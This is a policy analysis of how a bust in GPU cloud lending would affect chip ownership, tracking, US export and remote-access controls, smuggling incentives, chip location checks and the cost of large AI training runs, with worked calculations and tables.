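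A default on the Valor leases might go differently. If a judge accepted that Valor owns the GPUs, a bankrupt tenant would have to keep paying rent or return them. If the judge agreed with PwC that the leases are really loans, the tenant could keep the GPUs while Valor waited with the other secured creditors. Quinn Emanuel also expects lawsuits over the value of GPU collateral, and expects defaults to spread from one linked company to the next.

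Regulators keep most of their powers during a bankruptcy. The automatic stay has an exception for agencies that enforce public safety and similar laws, and export controls still apply to whoever holds the chips. Officials may even end up knowing more than they did before, because a bankrupt company must list its property in court filings and a sale order usually names the buyer. But the buyer acquires the assets, not the company, so it does not have to honor the old company's voluntary safety commitments.

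Some sites could change hands without any default. Meta has the option to leave its Hyperion data center in Louisiana every four years, according to Wirz. If it left, the investment firm Blue Owl would sell the site and repay the bondholders first, and Meta would cover any shortfall up to an agreed amount.

As of early December 2026, no large GPU cloud was known to have gone through a bankruptcy sale. The nearest precedent is Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that gave one lender its machines and kept its sites. A judge would also have little evidence for setting a price. As McNulty points out, aircraft lenders can rely on certified appraisers, standard maintenance logs and a global registry, while GPU lenders have little more than a rental index launched in 2024 and a new exchange for compute contracts. Lenders therefore have their own reasons to want the kind of chip registry that AI regulators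 have proposed.

### Four kinds of new owner

| Outcome | Number of owners | Records of where chips are | Customer checks | Regulator's leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale whole to a hyperscaler or AI lab | Same or lower | Good, since the site stays the same | The buyer's existing checks, or none needed if it uses the chips itself | High, because the buyer has other business to lose |
| Lenders rent it out | Same at first, higher if lenders split up the assets | Good while the cluster stays together | Depend on the operator the lenders hire | Moderate, because lenders want to leave soon |
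| Break-up and resale | Much higher | Poor after the first resale | None once a user owns its chips | Low |
| Purchase or rescue by a government | Same or lower | As good as the government requires | A condition of the rescue | Highest while the conditions last |

A cluster sold as a whole could go to a hyperscaler or a large AI lab, which already deals with regulators and has lawyers and security staff. Nvidia might also be able to acquire it, because Nvidia has guaranteed part of its customers' debt, and a guarantor that pays off a lender can usually take over the lender's claim on the collateral.

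A foreign buyer might need national security clearance from CFIUS, which can review sales that give a foreign company or person control of a US business. A working cluster sold with its site, staff and customers would normally count as a US business. Chips sold on their own may not, so a foreign company that bought several thousand GPUs from a liquidator could avoid the review, though export controls would still apply. A foreign lender does not usually need clearance to make a loan, but CFIUS can review the deal once a default is likely to give the lender control.

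The standard CFIUS process takes up to 105 days if it reaches the president, or longer if the parties withdraw and refile. At the earlier rate of decline, a cluster's rental value would fall by about 12% over 105 days. A 14-month review like Global Crossing's would cause a much larger loss, but even the smaller one gives creditors a reason to prefer an American bidder.

American buyers avoid that review, but they have to notify the antitrust agencies of a purchase this large. In a bankruptcy sale, the agencies have only 15 days to raise concerns or ask for more information. They might object to a sale that left most compute with a few companies, even though having few owners makes an AI regulator's job easier.

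**Lenders as landlords.** Whether lenders gain from renting out a cluster depends on the state of the market. If all 200,000 GPUs at Colossus were H100s, at late November's price they would bring in:

200,000 × $2.95 × 730 hours ≈ $431 million a month

About $16 million of that would go to electricity. Lenders owed $5 billion at 12.5% interest would recover their money in about 13 months. If a glut cut the rent to $1 an hour, they would need just over four years, by which time many of the chips might be obsolete. Both estimates are for a cluster whose chips are all rented all the time, and they exclude staff and repairs. Renting out the chips therefore suits lenders best after a credit squeeze that leaves rents high.

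Money-laundering laws require banks to check who their customers are, but not to ask what a tenant is training. A private landlord can set its own conditions. When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Musk reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and sees the condition as a business risk for Anthropic. Lenders that need the rent to recover their loan would have little reason to impose such a condition, because it could drive a tenant away.

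Colossus began with about 100,000 H100s, according to SpaceX. An H100 server usually holds eight of these chips, so a liquidator could break up the cluster and sell it as about 12,500 separate servers.

Chips sold in small lots are hard to find again. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably spot data centers of about 10,000 H100s or more, which draw around 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling towers. It cites a test in which an image classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container.

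These smaller sites can still train models large enough to matter to a regulator. At 40% of top speed, 5,000 H100s would take about 58 days to reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and 1,000 would take about 290 days. The buyer would also need fast links between the servers, which a liquidator might sell separately.

Newer chips are less suited to being sold in small lots. Nvidia sells many GB200s in liquid-cooled racks of 72 that work as one machine, and few small buyers have a building that can power and cool such a rack. Older air-cooled servers are the most likely to be split up and sold this way.

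**Purchase or rescue by a government.** A state could buy a cluster, lend to its operator, or pay for a new company to take it over. The United States did the last of these in 2009, when the Treasury financed the company that bought most of General Motors' business out of bankruptcy. The judge approved that sale about five weeks after the filing, and the government received about 61% of the new company. A state rescuing a cluster could require its operator to:

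- record the serial number and location of every chip, and report any move;
- obtain consent before selling chips, and bind later buyers to the same terms;
- check the identity of customers and report any training run above a set size;
- admit inspectors, and fit monitoring hardware when it becomes available;
- set aside some compute for public research or safety testing.

The first four are adapted from the terms that US security agencies obtained from Global Crossing's foreign owner. A government that lent money could also take the chips as collateral, which would give it a legal claim on any that the operator sold without consent. But a borrower can escape a loan's conditions by repaying it, as SpaceX did with xAI's debt, so conditions meant to last would have to be in a separate agreement or a license.

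State ownership creates a conflict of interest, because a government that earned rent from a cluster or used it for military work would have less reason to restrict it. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips or refuse to let anyone track the chips in military data centers.

### Which outcome is likeliest

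A large, modern cluster would probably be sold whole, because it needs its operators and its site. The 9% annual failure rate that McNulty cites comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, in which 148 GPUs and 72 memory units failed in 54 days. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have almost 50 failures a day. A faulty GPU can also corrupt calculations without stopping the job, so the new owner could spend weeks training a useless model. The operators learn which racks overheat and which cooling loops are unreliable, and McNulty says they don't write most of this down. A lender that took over the cluster after they had left would get much less for it.

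Colossus 1 was hard to use even for the company that built it. Besides its mismatched chips, Constantin reported, it had an aging network and was more than 10 miles from the two campuses SpaceX tried to connect it to. Anthropic still rented capacity there and at the newer Colossus II nearby, and SpaceX planned to provide that capacity in stages over May and June 2026. A new user can evidently take over a very large cluster within about two months if the site and network stay in place.

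The episode is evidence that a cluster could be sold whole and in working order, but weaker evidence that a hyperscaler would buy one to merge with its own network. It also took place during a shortage, when Anthropic needed any large cluster it could get. In a glut, the companies able to run Colossus might already have idle chips of their own.

What happens to the cluster therefore depends heavily on the type of bust. If credit dried up while customers still wanted compute, lenders could use the debt they were owed to bid for the cluster, keep the operating staff and rent it out until a stronger company bought it. In a deep compute glut, lenders would have few bidders for the whole cluster and earn too little rent to justify waiting, so they would be more likely to sell older servers separately and look for another tenant for the building.

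Small clusters are also more likely to be broken up, as are clusters in rented space when the chips' owner fails and the landlord wants a new tenant. A government purchase seems the least likely outcome unless the cluster does military work or several large operators fail at the same time.

### Whether chips would be harder to track

The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them, according to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million had Chinese owners, and about 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

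Much less is public about where the chips are. Epoch AI's catalog of individual data centers, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15% of the chips. Barnett, citing Epoch AI and a 2025 study by Pilz and colleagues, says the vast majority of AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, which would make tracking much easier.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. Barnett asks what would prevent governments from stopping dangerous training if they later decided to. Under the regime the paper describes, governments would move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centers. They would need to know where existing chips are, and Barnett rates losing that knowledge as difficult to reverse. Governments can watch the handful of factories that make new chips, but once chips have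 spread among many small owners, officials would have to find each chip and persuade or force its owner to cooperate. Barnett considers hidden facilities easier to deal with than widespread dispersal, although dealing with them would also take strong political support.

The reply to Barnett is that a bust might concentrate ownership, as Feeley expects, because stronger companies would buy failed neoclouds' clusters. SpaceX's purchase of xAI put Colossus under a richer owner before any default. Railway history gives this argument only limited support, since the five largest British companies held about the same share of the network before and after the crash.

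Barnett's concern would remain even if ownership became more concentrated, because it is about the absolute number of untracked chips, not their share of the total. One percent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, as many as Colossus had in 2025. Large companies could gain a bigger share of the world's compute while small buyers also acquired enough for a major training run.

Old chips do wear out, so an untracked stock would shrink if nobody added to it. But better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls to between a third and a sixtieth of its previous level each year. Even at the slowest of those rates, and with 9% of the chips failing each year, the surviving chips would gain in effect:

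0.91 × 3 ≈ 2.7 times a year

For as long as progress continued at that pace, the untracked chips would become more useful for training dangerous models even as they failed.

Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and give them access through the cloud instead. A bankruptcy judge could not easily apply such a policy without a law supporting it, because the judge's main task is to get creditors a good price. Barnett also wants chips that work only if their location can be verified, but that requirement would start with the next generation, so it would not cover the H100 servers most likely to be sold in small lots.

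## US chip export and remote-access rules when owners need customers

Chips that change hands in a bust remain under US export controls, which cover resales as well as the first sale. The controls became much broader on November 19, 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could lawfully rent them in another country. Now the owner of those chips may need a US license to serve such a company, and in a glut many owners would have few other customers.

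### Who needs a license

For years the US government did not count renting out computing power as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a January 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues export licenses. BIS reaffirmed it in 2014. Three license requirements now matter most:

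| What needs a license | Since | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips for China, or for a Chinese company operating elsewhere | October 2022 and November 2023 | None, though BIS considers some chips case by case |
| Advanced chips for a data center anywhere that supplies a large amount of compute to Chinese companies | November 2026 | Systems that recommend products or posts |
| Advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | November 2026 | Buyers with US headquarters, if the supplier files reports |

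A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The same rules apply to Macau and to other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that the license requirement also covers a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies with operations in countries like Malaysia might have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses.

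The limit for data centers is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The limit works out at about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. For training with 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take:

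10²⁵ ÷ (7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.40) ≈ 33 million seconds, or about 386 days

A Chinese customer can therefore still rent a small cluster without anyone needing a license, but not one that could train a large model quickly. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* gives the example of INF Tech, a Chinese company that rented 2,300 Blackwell GPUs through an Indonesian data center. If those were B200s, the number rented was almost seven times the new limit.

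Whoever ships the chips must apply for the license. The November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026), shifts that duty if a data center takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must then apply. Data centers that were already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case.

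### How BIS checks compliance

BIS relies on suppliers to question their customers. A supplier needs a license if it has "knowledge" of how a data center will use the chips, which includes being aware that a use is highly probable or deliberately avoiding finding out. Robinson (2026), in *Commerce makes overseas data centers answer for who rents their advanced chips*, explains that suppliers should collect each data center's checks on who owns its customers. If the data center cannot or will not provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt.

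The rule also covers some intermediaries. A Singaporean company that rents GPUs to train a model for a Chinese company counts as serving the Chinese company if the supplier knows about the arrangement. Data centers in Singapore will have to check their clients' direct and indirect ownership for shell companies, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026).

These controls work best while data centers are still buying chips. A supplier can refuse to ship the next order if an operator won't answer awkward questions, but in a bust the operator may have no next order. Future export restrictions are also little threat to a company that already has more chips than it can rent out. BIS can still penalize an operator that serves Chinese customers without a license, but it may have to find the violation without a supplier's help.

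The license requirement also appears not to cover an American data center that rents its chips to a Chinese company, because it applies only when someone sends chips abroad or transfers them within a foreign country. However, Robinson notes that BIS warned in 2025 that renting out compute for training could trigger other controls.

The Remote Access Security Act would make remote access subject to export controls. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl, but it has not become law. Senate bills would let Congress review licenses to sell advanced chips to China and would require the Commerce Department to track AI chips (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). In early December, lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls for the annual defense bill, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to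 Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. A tracking requirement would matter most in a bust, when chips change owners without a new order to alert the manufacturer.

### Owners and chipmakers in a glut

Ronit Jain, who runs a compute exchange called Liquid Compute, says neoclouds in Asia that had been renting to Chinese companies already have spare capacity and are trying to sell it to Americans (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*).

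If too few Americans want its compute, an owner could apply for a license, or rent to Chinese customers without one up to the limit at each site. Linked data centers share one limit, and Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to find out whether theirs would count as linked. Ten separate sites could lawfully supply about 3,300 B200s. A Chinese company could not easily train one large model across unlinked sites, but it could use them to run finished models for its users. A bust that left chips with many small owners would make more of this compute available without a license.

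Nvidia had set its own limit before the November rule. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, describes a quota under which at least 51% of an overseas partner's business must be non-Chinese. The quota gets harder to meet as non-Chinese customers leave. Suppose a data center rents 51 units of capacity to non-Chinese customers and 49 to Chinese ones, and the non-Chinese customers cut back to 30. If the quota applies to capacity actually rented, the data center can rent only about 29 units to Chinese customers, and about 41 stand idle. An owner in debt would be strongly tempted to hide who its customers were.

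Chipmakers would also want looser rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long opposed the limits on chip exports, and in a glut Nvidia would lose orders while its guarantees to customers came due. In January 2026, BIS relaxed its rules for selling some chips to China. It now considers each sale instead of expecting to refuse it, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The exporter must show that the sales will not divert factory capacity from American customers (Federal Register, 2026). That would be easy in a glut, when factories had capacity to spare.

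Another condition has the opposite effect. It caps shipments of a chip to China at 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American companies stopped ordering the chip, the number Nvidia could sell to China would stop growing just when it most wanted another market. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby against the cap.

Politics in late 2026 favored stricter rules. Huang resigned on November 12 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He had returned by early December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. A company that wanted the rule changed would therefore have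 to persuade them as well as the Commerce Department.

### Whether a glut would increase smuggling

Smuggling was extensive even while chips were scarce. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be more than a million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips.

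Stan reports that a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen in late November. Such a server usually holds eight GPUs. Rented out lawfully at Jain's price of $7.19 an hour per GPU, with no idle time, it would earn:

8 × $7.19 × 8,760 hours ≈ $504,000 a year

The grey-market price in Shenzhen therefore equals almost seven years of rent, before electricity costs. If a glut halved the rent and the grey-market price held, it would equal more than 13 years of rent. Smugglers and middlemen would take a large part of the money, but an owner near default might still get more from them than from any lawful tenant.

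A large supply of used chips would also make smuggling easier to hide. Buyers of new servers usually deal with Nvidia's partners, which keep records and have a lot to lose. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations in such purchases. A liquidator or small data center selling used servers keeps fewer records and has less experience with export law, and the servers can be resold several times before they leave the country.

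The best argument that smuggling would fall is that Chinese companies would have less reason to risk it if they could rent compute cheaply and legally. This argument has been weaker since November 19, because large rentals from data centers outside the United States now need a license. Lower rents in Malaysia therefore help Chinese companies much less, though lower rents in Texas could still help them because the license requirement appears not to cover American data centers. Chinese-made chips or generous licensing could also reduce demand for smuggled GPUs.

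November prices suggest that the two markets were diverging. Liquid Compute's B300 rent fell by 7% in less than four weeks, while Downing reported on November 9 that black-market prices had surged to $2.8 million a rack. The later Shenzhen figure is higher still, though the two reports may describe different equipment. If the divergence continued, a glut outside China would make smuggling more profitable, because smugglers could buy for less without cutting their own prices.

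It's unclear whether officials would enforce the rules more readily once no one could claim a shortage. Blocking a shipment would do less harm to lawful customers, but it could push a struggling data center into default, and its owners would tell the government so. BIS issued the November rule despite the scarcity, when rents were still near the year's high and a scandal had made the issue urgent.

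Enforcement also depends heavily on the governments of the countries that host the data centers. Malaysia has told 117 approved data center projects to comply, according to Stan, and was considering a law to oversee data centers and their use of powerful chips, according to iNews24, a South Korean news site. If local operators began to fail, such governments would have a reason to overlook forbidden customers. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

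### The Zankore loan

Zankore, an Indonesian AI cloud company that started in August 2026, shows how a license requirement and a credit squeeze can reinforce each other. It wants to borrow $3.1 billion for five years to buy Nvidia GPUs and rent them mainly to American financial technology companies. Five banks, including Citigroup and ING, agreed to provide the money and planned to sell parts of the loan to other lenders by the end of October. *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* (Faisal, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says they had not managed to do so by early December.

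An unsigned contract would give the loan unusual protection. For six years, Nvidia would buy any computing capacity that Zankore could not sell, up to 100 megawatts, all of the company's first phase. Zankore had also not approved the financial model that the other lenders needed to see, and S&P had warned that it might cut Nvidia's credit rating, which would make Nvidia's promise worth less.

A rough calculation suggests that lenders were not worried about rents at their November level. At two kilowatts per GPU, 100 megawatts would run about 50,000 GPUs. At Jain's B300 price and with no idle time, they would earn:

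50,000 × $7.19 × 8,760 hours ≈ $3.1 billion a year

That equals the whole loan, before the costs of power, staff, buildings and interest. Lenders who hesitate at these terms must doubt that the rents will last, the chips will arrive or the guarantee will hold.

The November rule added to the second of these doubts. Zankore's customers are all American, so it isn't selling to the companies the rule is meant to stop. But it is in Indonesia and is not headquartered in the US, so its chips need a license, and the banks must get BIS clearance before continuing with the deal. The rule cannot have caused the original delay, because the banks had missed their target almost three weeks before it took effect.

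The licensing rule could also reduce what lenders recover after a default. Transferring chips within Indonesia now requires a license unless the buyer is headquartered in the US. A bank that seized Zankore's GPUs could sell them to an American company fairly easily, but it would need a license to sell them to an Indonesian or Singaporean one. With fewer bidders, the chips would probably sell for less, so lenders have reason to charge a higher interest rate or lend less.

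American cloud companies in the same five countries have to meet only the reporting condition. Garekar expects this to create a two-tier market in Singapore. If local operators failed, American companies would be the natural buyers. Ownership of Southeast Asia's AI chips would then be more concentrated, and the US government could supervise the new owners much more easily.

### Does the rule add to the glut?

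Parekh quotes The Information's account of a SemiAnalysis report, which predicted that the rule would increase the supply of chips in the United States as sellers redirected them from Asia. The reasoning is sound, because owners who can no longer rent GPUs to Chinese companies have to find other customers, and the extra competition lowers rental prices.

Nvidia told partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the *No Red Flags* article. SemiAnalysis also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule. Chips that Nvidia has not yet delivered could go to the United States instead, if data centers there have enough power. GPUs already running in Asia don't need to move, because American customers can use them remotely.

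The rule probably frees a modest amount of capacity. If the head of General Compute is right that it frees about one gigawatt, that is around 500,000 GPUs at two kilowatts each, or about 2% of the AI chips that JPMorgan expects manufacturers to ship in 2027. The effect on rents could be disproportionately large, because long contracts tie up much of the world's compute and the freed chips would compete for the customers who are still looking.

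The timing also makes it unlikely that the rule caused November's fall in rents. Ornn's B300 index had been falling since mid-October, a month before BIS announced the rule. Chinese companies may have raised demand for a while. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarizes a report, citing three unnamed people, that Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad before Washington acted. New B300 orders were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to Stan, which doesn't suggest a glut.

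More capacity should become available around February 17, when existing Chinese rentals start to need licenses, and new chips will arrive throughout the year. If BIS refuses most applications, the rule could make an existing surplus noticeably worse. It would also leave the most distressed owners in the countries BIS considers most likely to divert chips to China.

### Location checks

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of the round trip. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so an answer from there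 would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive sooner, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot appear to be in Singapore unless someone copies its key.

A software update could let some chips already in use answer such messages, because Nvidia's data-center GPUs have had a built-in key for proving their identity since the H100. But the owner would have to install the update and keep the chip connected. A smuggler would do neither, and the chip would still run on older software.

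Officials would therefore have to look for chips that had stopped responding, which is harder in a glut. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 registered chips have been smuggled and no longer respond. If another 2,000 are offline for repair, one in five unresponsive chips is smuggled. If weak demand instead leaves another 20,000 switched off or in storage, the proportion falls to about one in 40. Inspectors would have to visit far more sites to find each smuggled chip, unless owners had to report every chip they switched off.

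Location checks would also have missed the business that the November rule is aimed at, because a check on a GPU in Malaysia returns the same result whether its tenant is Malaysian or Chinese.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Governments can apply customer checks to chips already sold, because the checks require no change to the hardware. The January rule on sales to China could serve as a model. Data centers that receive those chips must screen their remote users, and the license applicant must list every remote user from China and seven other places, including users with a parent company there, according to the Federal Register. Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that the US government has applied many similar requirements to particular countries and deals.

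The November rule makes such checks much more common, but the data center still does them itself. An owner with idle chips gains from accepting a weak explanation of who a customer is. Internet addresses are poor evidence of location when customers have a reason to hide, as bitcoin miners did after China's ban. Ownership documents and payments are better evidence, but a front company can supply those too. An outside auditor like the one Global Crossing's buyer had to accept would be harder to fool, especially if it could compare payments with the amount of compute each customer used.

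BIS may be able to demand such an audit when chips are resold. Morrison Foerster notes that the data center control applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale. If a lender in Malaysia wanted to sell a failed data center's GPUs to another local company, it would need a license, and BIS could require location software and audited customer records as conditions. BIS would have less opportunity to set these conditions if the buyer were American, because that buyer would not need a license under the five-country rule.

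## The price of a large training run in a glut

At the late-2026 rent of $3 an hour per H100, the compute to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, would cost about $21 million. If a glut cut the rent to $1 an hour, the same run would cost about $7 million. Many more organizations could afford that, but they would still need skilled people, a long series of experiments and a suitable cluster. Better training methods have also been reducing costs by at least the same proportion every year.

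### How to calculate the cost

The cost of renting chips for a training run is:

FLOP ÷ (top speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × 3,600 seconds) × price per GPU-hour

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes:

10²⁵ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 7.0 million GPU-hours

A price of $3 an hour is close to the market rate for an H100. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals was at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

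The newer B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so the same run takes 3.1 million GPU-hours. It would cost $29 million at the late-November price of $9.52 an hour that EconoTimes reported, which is more than on H100s. It would cost $20 million at SemiAnalysis's lower price of $6.62, which Сизов cites. Renters probably pay extra for the B200 because it has more memory, which helps when running finished models.

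The last column below is for a run the size of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. Leading companies rarely publish the compute behind their models, so there may have been larger runs.

| Chip and price per GPU-hour | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $3 | $21 million | $211 million | $1.05 billion |
| H100 at $1 | $7 million | $70 million | $351 million |
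| B200 at $9.52 | $29 million | $294 million | $1.47 billion |
| B200 at a third of that, $3.17 | $10 million | $98 million | $490 million |

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At that rate, $29 million is less than seven hours of spending. A fall in price would therefore hardly affect whether a leading company could afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it could determine whether a university or a start-up could. It would not by itself bring newcomers closer to the frontier, because a leading company that kept its budget the same could also buy three times as much compute.

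A public statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, allows a rough check of the formula. Epoch AI quotes him as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, cost "a few $10M's to train", and estimates that the training used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $3 an hour, the formula gives $76 million. That is a little high, as expected, because Anthropic doesn't pay public cloud prices. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that cost estimates based on cloud prices are about twice those based on hardware prices. Half of $76 million is $38 million, which fits Amodei's description, although Epoch AI inferred the FLOP figure from the model's test scores and rates it as imprecise.

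The 40% figure assumes a capable team and a good network. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed only 15 to 35% for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, based on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. They assumed even less for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from how well they score. At 15%, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes almost 19 million GPU-hours. An inexperienced group renting a badly connected cluster at $1 an hour would pay $19 million, nearly as much as a skilled group would pay at $3.

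### How far the price could fall

The floor for rents is what the chips cost to run, and most of that is electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI estimates that a data center at peak load needs 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs alone, because of the other parts of the servers, the network and the cooling. Epoch AI puts the average price of electricity for American data centers at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Together these give:

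0.7 kW × 2.44 × $0.0834 ≈ 14 cents an hour

The electricity for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore cost about $1 million.

Newer chips do the same work with less power. According to Epoch AI, a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $0.9 billion a year to operate, including staff and maintenance. If it holds about 500,000 Blackwell GPUs, at two kilowatts each, operating costs come to 21 cents per GPU-hour, and the run would cost just over $600,000.

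Rents would probably not stay near that floor for long. As compute gets cheaper, customers find more uses for it, and a hyperscaler can give idle chips to its own researchers instead of renting them out for almost nothing.

The full cost of owning the chips is a more useful comparison. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs a hyperscaler $8.5 billion a year when the price of the buildings and equipment is spread over their lives, or about $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years. With 500,000 GPUs running all the time, that is $1.94 or $2.97 per GPU-hour.

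Renting out a B200 at even a third of its late-November price would cover a hyperscaler's costs. Ordinary competition could push rents down that far as new data centers open, without a bust or even a glut. A neocloud that borrows at 15% needs a higher rent, so the same fall could bankrupt many neoclouds while hyperscalers continued to make money.

### A price fall measured in months of progress

Algorithmic progress also makes a given capability cheaper, by reducing the compute needed to reach it. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it falls by a factor of gᵗ in t years. A price fall by a factor of k saves as much money as t years of progress when gᵗ = k, so:

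t = ln k ÷ ln g

Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table uses both ends of that range and a value between them. The last row is for a B200 whose rent fell from $9.52 to its running cost.

| Fall in price | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 10-fold | 25 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 45-fold | 42 months | 20 months | 11 months |

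If algorithms keep improving at these rates, regulators should expect training to become cheap even without a bust. A threefold fall in rents would let a group with a given budget train a given model 3 to 12 months sooner.

Savings from a better algorithm last, whereas rental prices can rise again when a glut ends. The difference also matters to anyone who counts FLOP, because a better algorithm reduces the size of the run and a fall in prices leaves it unchanged.

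A bust could also slow the research that produces better algorithms. Suppose that rents fall threefold, but that progress slows from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 2. The price fall keeps training cheaper than it would otherwise have been until the lost progress adds up to the same factor:

ln 3 ÷ ln (3 ÷ 2) ≈ 2.7 years

After that, a given capability would cost more than if the bust had never happened, even if rents stayed low.

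Whether progress would slow depends partly on how much compute researchers could still buy. If the price of renting compute fell by two-thirds, a company that halved its research budget could buy 50% more compute than before, while one that cut its budget by three-quarters could buy 25% less.

### Costs that don't fall with the rent

The formula covers only the final run. For models developed up to 2024, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* puts computing hardware at 47 to 64% of total development cost, research staff (including equity) at 29 to 49%, and energy at 2 to 6%. If the price of hardware fell by two-thirds and the other costs stayed the same, the total would fall by 31 to 43%.

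A bust would also lower the cost of staff, because companies that closed or cut back would lay off engineers who know how to run large clusters. Barnett points out that few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, and that a government would struggle to recruit them unnoticed for a secret program. Mass layoffs would make such recruitment less conspicuous. But a group that only wanted to repeat what leading companies had done two years earlier could manage with less exceptional people.

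Experiments usually cost more than the final run. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on final runs with everything they spent on compute for research and development:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

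The rest went to tests at various scales, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. At these ratios, a $7 million final run would imply $31 million to $73 million of R&D compute in total. That compute would also be cheaper in a glut, but a newcomer who had budgeted only for the final run would run out of money early.

A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from published papers, rumors and the behavior of better models. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. Leaving the Hailuo video models out of MiniMax's final runs also lowers its share to about 12%, which eliminates its advantage. That figure is somewhat too low, because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. Three companies are too few to establish how much a follower saves.

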